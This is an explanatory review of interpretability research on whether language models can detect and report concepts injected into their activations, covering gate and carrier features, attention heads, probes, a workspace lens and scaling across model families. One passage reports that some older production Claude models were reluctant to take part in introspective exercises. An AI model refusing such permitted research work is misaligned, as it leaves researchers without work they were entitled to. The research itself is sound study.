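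The same thing happened with "monuments", which Gemma never detects. The carriers suppressed the gate there too, but less than for concepts that Gemma detects well, so some failures may come from suppression that is too weak. This explains only a little of the difference between garlic and silk, because the top gate's activation has a correlation of −0.228 with detection, which corresponds to about 5% of the variance.

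Rescaling may contribute to the inverted V alongside the carriers. The model rescales the stream to a standard length before each MLP reads it. Suppose the stream is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. After rescaling to length 1, a feature that reads the first number receives 3/5 = 0.6. Adding or subtracting 12 from the third number increases the length to 13, so the feature receives only 3/13 = 0.23. A large injection can therefore weaken unrelated features whatever its sign. Rescaling is unlikely to be the main cause, because resetting the carriers releases the gate and because the inverted V is much weaker in the base model, which rescales its stream in the same way.

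### Resetting gates and carriers

In this study, "ablation" means resetting a feature to its value in a clean run. Ablating gates turns them back *up*, which should make the model answer "no" more often. The researchers tested this on 100 randomly chosen concepts and also copied features from injected runs into clean ones.

| Change | Detection before | Detection after |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the top gates in an injected run | 39.5% | 10.1% |
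| Reset 441,000 carriers in an injected run | 38.6% | 13.8% |
| Copy injected gate values into a clean run | about 0% | at most 25.1% |
| Copy injected carrier values into a clean run | about 0% | about 10.5% |

The researchers chose the gate features because they push hardest towards "no", so turning them back up was bound to restore some "no" answers. A better test is the comparison with the 200 features that push hardest towards "yes", which they chose with the same formula. Resetting those made no meaningful difference, and copying them into clean runs produced almost no reports. An injection therefore seems to work mainly by weakening the push towards "no" rather than by adding a push towards "yes".

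Detection fell gradually as the researchers reset more carriers, so no small group of them is necessary. In contrast, resetting fewer than 200 gates was enough for a larger drop. Resetting the 441,000 carriers, about 7% of the transcoder features above the injection, comes close to undoing the injection's effect on the MLPs, so it is a little surprising that Gemma still detected 13.8% of injections.

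Copying the carriers into a clean run produced roughly a quarter as many reports as the injection itself (last row of the table). If the injection reached the gates entirely through the carriers, as in the simplest version of the account, copying them should have worked almost as well. Either much of the signal takes other routes, or the transcoders represent the carriers imperfectly.

A separate calculation supports the importance of the top gate. The researchers estimated each feature's contribution by multiplying two rates of change:

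contribution = (change in feature ÷ change in strength) × (change in answer ÷ change in feature)

A feature that responds strongly to injections but doesn't influence the answer scores zero. The score adds up contributions over the whole range from zero to full strength, because the rates change as the injection gets stronger. For "bread", both food-related and general features fed into carriers in the middle layers, which converged on the top gate in layer 45.

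### More than one "yes" direction

A much simpler explanation, without carriers or gates, would be that one direction in the residual stream promotes "yes" answers. Gemma would then appear to detect any concept whose vector points that way.

The researchers tested this by dividing the concepts into 242 that Gemma detected on at least 32% of trials and 258 that it detected less often. They averaged the vectors in each group and took the difference between the averages as the candidate direction. Each concept vector can be split into a part along this direction and a remainder. They swapped one part at a time between the groups. For example, "garlic" might keep its own remainder but get the part along the candidate direction from "silk".

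| | Original vector | Part along the direction swapped | Remainder swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-detected concepts | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Poorly detected concepts | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Both swaps had effects of similar size. If only the candidate direction mattered, the first would have exchanged the two groups' detection rates and the second would have changed nothing. The researchers repeated the test with the direction that best predicted detection rates in a linear model, and swapping the remainder then had the larger effect. It lowered the better-detected group's rate from 65.3% to 31.6%, while swapping the part along the direction lowered it to 49.6%.

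These swaps can't rule out every single-direction explanation. If the true "yes" direction lay at an angle to the one the researchers picked, both parts of each vector would contain some of it.

The test with opposite injections avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on picking a direction. Gemma detected both the difference between two concept vectors and its reverse for 23.3% of pairs of well-detected concepts, but only 3.2% of pairs of poorly detected ones.

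A detector that responded to large movements either way along one line could still produce this result. The researchers therefore removed the candidate direction from the well-detected vectors and extracted the three main remaining directions. One runs from concrete to abstract and another from emotions to professions. Each triggered reports on its own, and pushing either way along them could do so. Together, these results are good evidence that detection is non-linear and uses several directions.

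The candidate direction alone still explains 31% of the variation in detection rates between concepts, compared with 44% for a linear prediction from the whole concept vector. Activations of 4,500 features in higher layers explain 62%. The researchers take this higher figure as a sign of further non-linear computation, although features nearer the answer would probably predict it better anyway.

The direction seems related to confidence. It promotes words such as "facts" and "knowledge" at one end and "confused" and "ambiguous" at the other. Adding it during ordinary conversations makes Gemma's replies more enthusiastic and assertive, and less cautious. Gemma may therefore report some concepts partly because their vectors make its replies bolder.

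But one result suggests that the model also computes something closer to surprise. When the researchers calculated the direction from activations at layer 45 instead of layer 37, adding it made Gemma's answers express more surprise as well as more confidence. The layer-37 direction did not have this effect. The layers in between appear to add a signal that something is new or out of place.

### A general habit of answering "no"

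The gates are poor candidates for a dedicated module, because they respond to so much ordinary text. The examples that activate them most include advice on teaching children to say "no", a seller's answer to whether a wheel cover will scratch the wheels, and adverts that tell readers to "look no further". One gate responds to "NonCommercial" in a copyright licence. The carriers look equally ordinary, and a feature for geological terms, for example, presumably exists because it helps Gemma read and write about geology.

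If the gates are this general, injections should also weaken "no" answers to other questions, as they did in the open-weight models tested in *Introspection or entropy*. A set of general "no" features that many injections suppress would explain both results. It is not yet known whether injections suppress Gemma's gates during unrelated questions, or whether resetting the gates affects Gemma's answers to those questions. Testing both would show how specific the gates are to self-report.

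The circuit does somewhat better on dissociability. Resetting the gates removed about three quarters of Gemma's detections, but its ability to name the concept when told that it had detected one fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so much of the information was still there. On a trial with "irony", Gemma denied noticing an injected thought and then compared itself to a character in a philosophical joke. However, a general "no" switch would produce the same pattern, because it could block the report without removing the concept.

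The best argument for something more specialised is that the circuit develops during post-training. In the base model, the top gate's inverted V is much weaker, and no layer stands out when the researchers replace MLP outputs. But preference training on ordinary tasks is enough to produce some detection, so the circuit need not have developed for self-report. The circuit also isn't just the model's refusal mechanism, since the gates keep their shape when the researchers remove the direction behind refusals.

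The arrangement also resembles one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where familiar names suppress the default "can't answer" features. In both models, the default response continues until there is enough evidence to turn it off. A commenter on the forum version of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports a related pattern in refusals, where a normally inactive attention head in Qwen3-8B responds to harmful requests and disabling it weakens several later heads by 5 to 26%. Such switches may be a common result of post-training, which often has to teach a model when to depart from its usual response.

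It is also unclear whether the circuit adjusts for context, which Lindsey argued in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* an anomaly detector must do. The Gemma experiments do not test this, because they compare injected and clean runs of a few fixed prompts, none about bread or granite. A detector that ignored context could do just as well. If the carriers ignored context, a long conversation about geology might suppress the gates much as injecting "granite" does. The report of apples on "Trial 30" at least shows that text alone can cause a false report.

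On this evidence, the narrow-circuits hypothesis fits the gates fairly well. They are a small group of features that control this report, and they seem to come from a more general ability to answer "no". The carriers are closer to what the depth hypothesis predicts. Hundreds of thousands of features with everyday uses are hardly a specialised component, and they are useful here because later layers can combine them.

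### How far to trust the transcoders

Zou and colleagues point out that a transcoder is a separately trained approximation, so its features may not match the steps the model takes. This is a reason for caution about the gates and carriers, but not about the replacement of the layer 45 MLP's output, the swaps or the opposite injections, which don't use transcoders.

The feature experiments are also safer than they might have been. In *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic researchers studied a replacement model, in which transcoders stand in for the MLPs. The Gemma researchers kept the original model running and only added a correction to its MLP outputs:

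correction = (target activation − current activation) × d

Moving Gemma's activations along the direction d therefore caused the changes in its answers, but it is still uncertain whether d corresponds to a natural unit of the model's computation.

Transcoders that span several layers can misrepresent the number of steps in a circuit. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model with a known mechanism, in which such transcoders reproduced the behaviour but replaced a deep circuit with a sum of shallow ones, hiding how the behaviour came about. The Gemma transcoders each cover a single layer, so they can't skip layers in this way, but they could still split up the computation within a layer differently from the MLP.

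The count of 441,000 carriers is especially hard to interpret. To count as a carrier, a feature had to become more active with stronger injections, suppress the top gates, and have a nonzero correlation with both detection and naming. Almost any active feature will have some correlation with these, so the last condition excludes very little. A smaller transcoder would also have fewer features to count. The finding that the evidence is spread widely is more secure than the exact count.

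The comparison with the base model has a similar weakness, because the researchers used transcoders trained on the post-trained model for both models. If the gate feature is a poor match for anything in the base model, its inverted V would look weaker for that reason alone. The layer-by-layer replacements don't have this problem, but the base model can't tell injected runs from clean ones, so there was no real detection to locate.

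### Attention heads or MLPs

The study of Gemma 3 27B found little role for individual attention heads, while Zou and colleagues could turn reports on and off with 32 of them. Much of this disagreement may come from differences in where the researchers placed the injection.

Zou and colleagues inject at a single word and read the answer at the end of the prompt, so only attention can carry the effects there. Lindsey's injection also covers the end of the prompt. The vector is therefore already in the residual stream at the token where the model chooses between "yes" and "no", and an MLP there can read it without attention.

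*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* follows Lindsey's method. It doesn't specify which tokens receive the injection, but the results fit his arrangement. At the last token of the prompt, the carriers are most common in layer 38, the first layer above the injection, as would be expected if the vector were already present at that token.

As injections get stronger, the last token attends more to earlier injected tokens, and this continues for several layers. But the increase is similar for the 20 concepts Gemma detects best and the 20 it detects worst, so it doesn't explain which injections the model reports.

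The study's attention tests were also not designed to find a group like the gate heads. In one, the researchers took the 50 heads with the most influence on the answer and trained linear probes to tell well-detected from poorly detected concepts, before and after each head added its output. No head noticeably improved the probes, and accuracy changed by an average of −0.1 percentage points. But a head that carried the signal equally well for every concept would fail this test even if detection depended on it. In the other, the researchers replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time, which had minimal effects. Like Fonseca Rivera and Africa's test, this would miss a group spread over several layers.

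Zou and colleagues studied only attention and left the MLPs to future work. Their results are compatible with MLP features performing the last step. In Gemma 3 12B, the gate heads and router heads lie between 44% and 60% of the way up the network. The gate features in the 27B model begin at 73%, equivalent to about layer 35 of the 12B model's 48. The heads could therefore supply the last token with evidence of a change, and features in higher layers could then suppress the default answer there.

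No experiment has yet traced this whole path in a single model, but there is good evidence from another model that attention can supply the information detection needs. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that could detect injections only from its cached keys and values. It detected 39.9% of them when the prompt included an accurate explanation of introspection, compared with 0.3% without one.

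## What the layers between a state and its report contribute

According to the depth hypothesis, a model can report a state because enough layers remain above it to produce the report. Researchers have studied what those layers contribute within single models in two ways. They either inject a concept at different layers and record where reports succeed most often, or inject it at one layer and trace its effects through the layers above.

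### Where an injection works best

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* shows that Opus 4.1 was best at noticing a thought injected about two thirds of the way through its layers, with a sharp peak there. When the injection was in later layers, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without first recognising an injection. Other Claude models also tended to do best with injections in the later half of their layers, though not always with such a clear peak. Gemma 3 27B detected injections most often in the middle layers, but its success at naming the concept kept rising towards the late layers.

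The depth hypothesis would predict this. A vector near the model's final layers needs few steps to push its word into the answer, but the model has few layers left to work out that the word doesn't belong there.

However, other things also change with the injection layer. Lindsey took each concept vector from the layer he injected it into, so, as he points out, the profile depends both on where the model represents concepts and on how it processes them. A vector from a low layer may capture a word's form better than its meaning. Strong injections also garble the model's text, and a strength that is harmless at one layer could be disruptive at another.

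A made-up formula shows how little a peak proves. Let x be the height of the injection, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Suppose the quality of the concept vector grows as x², and the chance of completing a report is proportional to the share of layers left, 1 − x. Then

success ∝ x²(1 − x)

The slope of this curve is proportional to 2x − 3x², which is zero at x = 2/3, so success peaks two thirds of the way up even though no layer does anything special. If quality grew in proportion to x instead, the peak would be at the halfway point, close to where Lindsey found it for prefilled words. Both curves are broad. On the first, an injection at the halfway point would still do 84% as well as one at the peak. Opus 4.1's peak looks sharper than that, so something more specific may happen near that layer. But a high threshold for reporting could also turn a broad peak into a narrow one.

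### When the answer takes shape

Tracking a fixed injection through the layers above it avoids some of these problems, because the vector and the damage stay the same. In Zou and colleagues' ten-word task, the position became clear abruptly at the router heads, which are 53% to 67% of the way up the three networks and 17 to 29 layers above the injections.

Locating an injection may not take that many layers of computation. The models use the same heads to answer ordinary multiple-choice questions, so the information may be present much earlier but go unused until those heads. To find out, researchers need to compare what the activations contain with what the model answers.

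### A trace that comes before the report

Rubin and colleagues made this comparison at several stages of training in OLMo 3 32B, a 64-layer model whose developers published its weights from every stage. The model had to identify which of nine sentences contained an injection. A linear probe had to identify the same sentence from the activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. They trained each probe on 288 labelled trials but gave the model no worked examples.

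The injected vector was four times as long as a typical activation, and the probe read layer 24. Guessing would give 11.1%.

| Stage of training and injection layer | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, layer 0 | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens, layer 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model, layer 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model, layer 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

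After 8.4 billion tokens of training, a probe could find the location on almost every trial, but the model's answers were no better than chance. The model already had all 64 of its layers but lacked weights that turned the information into the right digit, which it acquired before any post-training. This counts against the simplest version of the depth hypothesis, in which a network with enough layers and a clear enough state reports that state accurately. But 8.4 billion tokens is a tiny part of a training run of several trillion, and the model may have been unable by then to answer any question of this form, whether about itself or about the sentences.

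The drop in correct answers from layer 0 to layer 6 is harder to explain by depth. Moving the injection up six layers leaves 57 layers above it instead of 63, a reduction of about 10%, but correct answers fell by more than half. The probe lost only 16 percentage points. The kind of change must therefore matter more than the number of layers left to process it. As in the experiments of Hahami and colleagues, an injection at layer 0 may resemble a strange word in the text, which ordinary training prepares a model to handle.

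The exact figures warrant some caution. Rubin and colleagues chose the layer 0 setting after seeing results for many combinations of layer and strength, because it gave the released model its best score. Vectors of the same relative length may also disrupt the network more at one layer than the other.

#### Traces in networks that have learned nothing

Before training, a network's weights are random and it can't report anything, but a probe still found the altered sentence on 37.2% of trials. Rubin and colleagues then tested three other random networks with no question in the prompt. They injected a random direction eight times as long as a typical activation and applied a probe to line breaks after the list. The probe was right 31.5% of the time immediately after the list and 21.5% 256 tokens later. Without an injection, the scores were 11.5% and 10.9%.

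The trace travelled through attention. When the researchers blocked attention to the altered sentence above the injected layer, the trace vanished from the later tokens. Even a head with random weights copies a scrambled version of whatever it attends to, and a probe can learn to unscramble it. The probes were rather brittle, however, and their scores fell from 21 to 29% on new numbered lists to 11 or 12% when the researchers removed the numbering.

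Oddly, the trained model seemed to pass on less to distant tokens than the random ones did. After 256 tokens, a probe scored 14.3% with the strongest injection and 14.1% with none. Rubin and colleagues draw no conclusion from this, because they can't explain why the score without an injection was above chance.

### Why a readable trace is not a report

Suppose the stream at the answer token has only two numbers. It is (3, 1) when researchers have altered sentence 1 and (3, −1) when they have altered sentence 2. A probe trained on labelled examples can use the second number to identify the altered sentence every time. But if the model's own weights compute the scores for "1" and "2" from the first number, the scores are the same in both cases, and the model's answers are no more accurate than chance. The model could report the location if its weights used the second number, without a clearer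 trace or another layer.

A successful probe is most informative when the model fails, because it rules out the explanation that the information never reached the place where the model needed it.

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) looked for this gap in eight open-weight assistants with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. While a model read a question from a standard benchmark, Ferrara altered its activations (at layer 16 in the main experiments) and then asked whether its computation had changed. The alterations included scaling activations up or down and setting them to zero, so most had no particular concept for the model to name. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a random altered trial gets a stronger "yes" than a random unaltered one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

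In the largest experiment, with 11,216 pairs of trials on two of the models, the score was 0.5007. With so many trials, Ferrara could put an upper limit of 0.0015 on any advantage over guessing. Linear probes at layer 16 nevertheless detected the alteration with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral 7B, and at the higher layers tested they made no errors on 48 new examples. Ferrara also fine-tuned the Qwen model to report a similar kind of change. It then answered all 200 test trials correctly, including the half in which the alteration was in a direction not used in training. Fine-tuning added no layers, so the model's original 28 were enough to produce these reports.

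Ferrara concludes that the failure is in the path from the internal state to the verbal report, but the probes don't quite establish this. They read an average of the activations over all the prompt's tokens, including those Ferrara had altered directly, whereas a model has to answer from the last token. The signal may have been strong on average but weak at that token. Rubin and colleagues' probe doesn't have this weakness, since it read the answer token itself.

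The chance-level scores also apply only to the planned alterations. As a control, Ferrara sometimes perturbed the same layer in a random direction. GLM-4-9B then reported that its computation had changed on 38% of trials, compared with 7% after a planned alteration and 5% after none. Ferrara interprets this as a reaction to disturbance in general. It could also be a bias towards "yes", as in other experiments of this kind, but either way the random perturbations affected the model's answers.

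A yes-or-no answer can also hide a signal. Qwen2.5-7B answered "no" on every usable trial, so its score was necessarily 0.5. But when asked how sure it was, it gave an average confidence of 0.62 after an alteration and 0.86 without one, and these ratings distinguished the two cases with a score of 0.647. I think this is weak evidence, because it was the best of eight results and damaged activations might make a model less confident about anything.

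### Signals that fade near the top

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a stronger signal in the intermediate layers than in the model's final answer. They made injections at layers 21 to 42 of a 64-layer Qwen model, and only in an earlier turn of the conversation. To see what the model would answer at each layer, they used the *logit lens*, which applies the network's output matrix directly to the stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers.

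Trials with and without an injection looked the same until about layer 48. The difference was greatest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100%. That probability then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers, and with the plainest version of the prompt the model answered "no" almost every time. Layer 58 is 91% of the way up the model, although the researchers describe the signal as emerging in the middle layers.

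It is unclear whether the last layers suppress a report that earlier layers had prepared. Gemma's gate features, which promote a default "no", suggest how suppression might work, though they begin earlier, at 73% of the network's depth. The output matrix is made for the last layer, so an extreme probability at layer 60 need not mean that the model was about to say "yes". Signals unrelated to the next word may also fade in the last layers anyway. When Lindsey told Opus 4.1 to think about aquariums while copying an unrelated sentence, the activations represented aquariums in the upper half of the network, but this signal had returned to its normal level by the final layer.

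Two larger models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, showed the same fading. The layers that best revealed which concept the researchers had injected were also higher up in these deeper networks. This suggests that the whole process stretches with the network, at least in these three models. If the extra layers only added processing after a state had formed, the peak could have stayed at the same layer, with more layers above it.

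#### What the prompt changes

When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added an explanation to the prompt, detection of injected vectors rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%. The weights, layers and injected vectors were the same, so a shortage of layers can't be why the model almost never reported the vectors without the explanation.

The explanation increased the effect of an injection on the model's answer, as well as making the model more likely to say "yes" in general. An injection moved the model towards "yes" by about 0.4 logits without the explanation and about 4.4 logits with it. If the explanation had only lowered the threshold for saying "yes", the injection would still have added about 0.4. These figures are rough because they come from percentages averaged over nine concepts, but the difference is large. Presumably the explanation affects what the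 later tokens retrieve from the cache.

Whether the prompt is accurate doesn't seem to matter much. The researchers tested 24 combinations of question and background text, and scored each by averaging its accuracy on trials with and without an injection. When the question correctly stated that they might have injected a concept into the activations, adding an explanation as background text brought accuracy to 70%. When the question wrongly stated that they had fine-tuned the weights, the same explanation brought it to 84%. A vague question about whether any concept seemed salient also reached 84%, with only meaningless filler as background text. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanation lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

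The control questions leave some doubt about what the model detects. Injection hardly changed its answers to easy factual questions. But on questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injection raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points. In several conditions, this increase was larger than the increase on the question about injections. Part of the effect may therefore be a general response to uncertainty.

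Even with the plain prompt, some information about which concept the researchers had injected reached the answer token. When they gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts, its scores for the numbers carried 0.61 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which one they had injected. The explanation raised this to 1.05 bits.

### A workspace for things a model can say

The experiments so far show that a model can have information it doesn't report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines what distinguishes the information a model can report, using global workspace theory from neuroscience. As Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains, the brain constantly adjusts our posture without our being able to say how, while we can describe, control and reason with only a small part of its activity. The theory attributes this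 difference to a shared store whose contents are available to many processes at once.

To look for such a store in Claude models, the researchers developed a relative of the logit lens. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the stream affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix J. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens reading for a stream h is

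softmax(W J h)

where W is the model's output matrix. If J changed nothing, this would be the logit lens. Each word in the vocabulary gets its own direction, along which a push makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. The researchers treat the few directions that are strongly active at a given moment, typically about 25, as the contents of the workspace. These account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations.

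In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readings made little sense in roughly the first third of the network. From about 38% of the way up, they corresponded to ideas relevant to the task, and from about 92%, they mostly predicted the next word. The researchers checked the lower boundary without the lens by blending two country names into one input vector in varying proportions. In the low layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions, but from about 38% upwards they settled on one country or the other.

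The band's upper boundary is close to the layers where the signal faded in the Qwen model. The best injection layer in Opus 4.1 is well inside the band, while Zou and colleagues and Rubin and colleagues got their best results near the bottom of their networks. If other models have a similar band, these experiments tested different things, because only a change within the band can directly alter what the model can report.

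#### What an introspective report uses

The researchers split ordinary concept vectors, made with Lindsey's method, into a part inside the workspace and a remainder. The workspace part accounted for 6 or 7% of the variance. In one test, they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another just before it answered. Swapping the workspace part put the new item among the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. In the injected-thought experiment, the model reported the concept far more often when they injected the workspace part than when they injected the remainder, even when the remainder was several times stronger.

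The comparison exaggerates what the workspace part does in a normal injection because the researchers scaled both parts to the same length. The workspace part has only 6 or 7% of the variance, which makes it about a quarter as long as the whole vector, so scaling made it about four times stronger. A second test addresses this by letting the remainder act while holding the matching workspace directions at their usual values. The remainder then had no effect on the swaps and almost none on the injection reports, so whatever influence it had must have passed through the workspace.

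They also looked for attention heads that carry workspace contents between tokens. Using only the weights, they selected the 1% of heads in the band that copy workspace directions most strongly and faithfully. Disabling these heads reduced reports of injected concepts from 54% to 9% of trials, while disabling random heads from the same layers didn't reduce the reports. Disabling the selected heads changed the model's most likely next word at only 5% of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2% for the random heads.

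This is the best evidence so far that introspective reports depend on general-purpose components. The researchers in this study chose heads for a general function and then found that self-report depended on them, whereas Zou and colleagues searched for heads that controlled a self-report and then had to find out what else those heads did. Nobody has checked whether the two sets of heads overlap, although they lie at similar relative depths.

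However, the experiment tests only how the model names a thought, because its reply already began with a claim to have detected one. When there was no injection, Sonnet 4.5 usually completed this claim with "elephant". The word had also appeared in the lens reading earlier in the prompt, at the comma after "If so", and the researchers suspect that the model's answer came partly from there. If that is right, even a false report of an injection can reflect something in the activations. The "apple" guesses of Qwen and Llama might have a similar source, but no one has checked.

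### Does a workspace make a separate monitor unnecessary?

To report what a concept is, a model probably uses a general workspace of internal representations that it can put into words. It draws on this workspace to name an injected thought or a sport it has just chosen, and also for tasks that have nothing to do with self-report. When Sonnet 4.5 is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it represents "spider" without writing it, and replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. When researchers removed the most active workspace directions across many layers, accuracy on such two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions.

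Using the workspace also takes multiple layers. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 represented 21 most strongly about 71% of the way through its layers, 42 about eight percentage points later and 49 only in the final layers. If noticing a state, judging it and naming it were also separate steps, each would take up some of the band's layers. A model with more layers could then fit in more steps, unless each step took proportionally more layers too.

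The workspace doesn't contain all the information a model has about its own processing. Sonnet 4.5 tracks how many characters it has written on a line so that it can break lines at the right width. When it was only continuing a passage, no numbers appeared in the lens readings, and altering the number directions didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at 20 positions, and the same alteration changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model used the information in both cases, but it became reportable only on request, so the gap between a trace and a report also occurs without injection.

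A model may not need the workspace to notice that something is wrong. The workspace researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its workspace while it read the question. The model then called the passage French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But it still continued the text in Spanish, and it still noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence into the passage. The model might detect an injection in the same automatic way and need the workspace only to name the concept. That would fit the finding that models often detect injections they can't identify. The language test used only eight passages. It also altered only the name of the language, so the model could have noticed the switch through other contents of the workspace.

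A workspace can make a state available, but to report that a thought doesn't belong, a model must also have compared the state with what it would expect from the context. Some evidence hints that the results of such comparisons can enter the workspace too. When researchers told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about a concept while it copied a sentence, the concept usually appeared in the lens readings anyway, along with words such as "damn" and "failed". "Damn" appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% in the base model and none when the model was told to think about the concept. The researchers suggest only tentatively that these words are a trace of self-monitoring, since the instruction might have produced them whether or not the model failed.

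Researchers have also not found out what determines which information enters the workspace. A specialised monitor could still exist where information enters, writing its results into the workspace that the rest of the network shares.

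## Whether larger models introspect more accurately

If the depth hypothesis is right, larger models should report their states more accurately, because they usually have more layers. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) examines whether introspection emerges with scale or is also present in small open-weight models. The claim that it emerges with scale can mean two things.

The strong form of the claim is that introspective accuracy rises predictably with model size, as the ability to predict text does. Prediction error falls along a smooth curve as models grow, so researchers can test a few small models and forecast a larger one's error fairly well. If introspection behaved like this, researchers could use results from models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to estimate roughly how accurately a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family could report its internal states.

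The weak form of the claim is only that the best introspectors are among the most capable models. This could be true even if size had no effect, for instance if one company's post-training produced the ability and that company also happened to make very capable models. The published results fit the weak form, although they include few independent cases. The strong form has little support so far.

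### Nine Claude models

Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* compares nine Claude models, from Haiku 3, Sonnet 3 and Opus 3 up to Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic doesn't publish how many parameters or layers they have, so outsiders can't plot their accuracy against size. Lindsey listed them by release date, which he says roughly matches their order of capability, except that Opus 3 beats the newer 3.5 models in some areas.

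Opus 4 and 4.1 named injected concepts more often than the other seven models. Among those seven, scores did not follow capability closely. This counts against the strong claim, which makes a prediction about every pair of models.

The weak claim passes this test, but it could have passed by chance more easily than it seems. If introspection were unrelated to capability, the two best introspectors out of nine would be the two most capable models only one time in 36. But Opus 4.1 is an update of Opus 4, so they are hardly separate cases. If we count them as one, there are eight models, and the most capable would introspect best by chance one time in eight.

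The scores are also noisy. Lindsey scored each model at the layer and strength where it did best, testing 50 concepts at each setting. If a model's true success rate were 10% at each of 40 settings, its best measured rate would average about 20%. Ranking models by their best scores can therefore put them in the wrong order when their true rates are close. Opus 4.1's lead is more reliable than this suggests, because its successes peaked at one layer and a second experiment peaked at the same layer.

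The same models mostly led in Lindsey's other experiments. Opus 4 and 4.1 were best at telling injected thoughts from text, and when he injected a prefilled word beforehand, they accepted it as their own more often than other models did. When he asked models what they were thinking about, Sonnet 4 joined the two Opus models well ahead of the rest. These three models make up the Claude 4 generation, and Sonnet is the middle tier, so a change in training between generations may matter as much as size. Asking what a model is thinking about is also the least demanding test, because the injection can produce a correct answer just by making the model more likely to say the injected word.

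One experiment found the opposite trend. Lindsey told models to think about a word, or not to think about it, while they copied out an unrelated sentence, and measured how strongly their activations represented the word. All the models represented it more strongly when told to think about it, but the difference between the two conditions was typically larger in the older and less capable models. The experiment measured control over an internal state rather than the accuracy of a report, so it doesn't contradict the claim about reports, but it does show that related abilities need not improve together.

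#### The same base model with different manners

Lindsey also tested unreleased "helpful-only" versions of these models, which Anthropic had trained from the same base models to avoid refusals. Some of the older production models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and their helpful-only versions did better. The helpful-only versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 all named the injected concept significantly more often than they raised false alarms. Other helpful-only models raised many false alarms, which no production model did in 100 trials.

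Differences in post-training may therefore be hiding a trend among the seven weaker models. If some of them could detect injections but had learned to decline such questions, their scores would look unrelated to capability even if detection improved steadily with it. Likewise, the leading models may score higher simply because post-training made them more willing to answer. Lindsey says it is unclear whether the gaps between the assistants come from pretraining, post-training or both.

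### Best settings and average settings

Hahami and colleagues compared models within families, which removes some of these differences. They tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma 4 models with about 2, 4 and 26 billion, asking each which sentence in a list contained an injection. Accuracy rises steeply with size at each Llama model's best layer and injection strength, but barely rises when averaged over all the layers and strengths tested.

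| | Layers | Best setting, five sentences | Best setting, ten sentences | Average setting, ten sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 16 | at most 20% | 15.4% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3B | 28 | about 65% | 100% | 14.4% |
| Llama 8B | 32 | about 88% | 100% | 16.8% |

Guessing gives 20% with five sentences and 10% with ten, so the columns need a common scale:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (100% − chance)

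When scores are rescaled so that 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect, the 3B and 8B models score 56% and 85% with five sentences at their best settings, but average only 5% and 8%. The 1B model's average is slightly below zero. The models rank in the same order on both measures, but someone who saw only the averages would conclude that none of them can do much.

The two measures differ so much because the injection works at very few settings. Suppose a model always answers correctly at those settings and guesses at all the others. With ten sentences, its average is

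average = 10% + 90% × share of settings that work

An average of 16.8% requires 7.6% of settings to work. The researchers tested every third layer at four strengths, giving 44 settings for the 8B model and 40 for the 3B model. About three working settings would be enough for the 8B model, and two for the 3B model. The best score therefore shows whether a model can locate an injection in at least one setting, while the average mostly reflects how wide the range of suitable settings is.

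Neither the best score nor the average is a neutral measure of introspection. The best score depends on a single favourable setting, and it can reach a ceiling, as it did here for the 3B and 8B models with ten sentences. The average can be lower for deeper models because high scores came only from injections in the first few layers, and a deeper model has more layers above those. For example, if injections worked only at the two lowest layers tested, those would be a third of the layers tested in the 1B model but under a fifth in the 8B model. The 8B model would then have a lower average without being any worse at the task.

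The 3B and 8B models also had higher best scores with ten sentences than with five, which is hard to explain. Longer lists are harder, and the five-sentence test covered more strengths, which should have raised its best scores. But that test also used 1,000 concepts, compared with 50 in the other, and the larger set may have included harder ones. Whatever the reason, the discrepancy makes the steepness of the 65-to-88 rise look less reliable than its direction.

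The models also had to say which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. Their average scores were 30.2%, 41.6% and 44.1%, rising with model size but staying below the 50% expected from guessing. Because the researchers swapped the strengths within each trial, a model that always gave the same answer would also score 50%. A score of 30% suggests that the model usually picked the weaker injection, perhaps because a very strong one corrupted the sentence it was added to. The larger models made this error less consistently. At their best settings, the 3B and 8B models again scored 100%.

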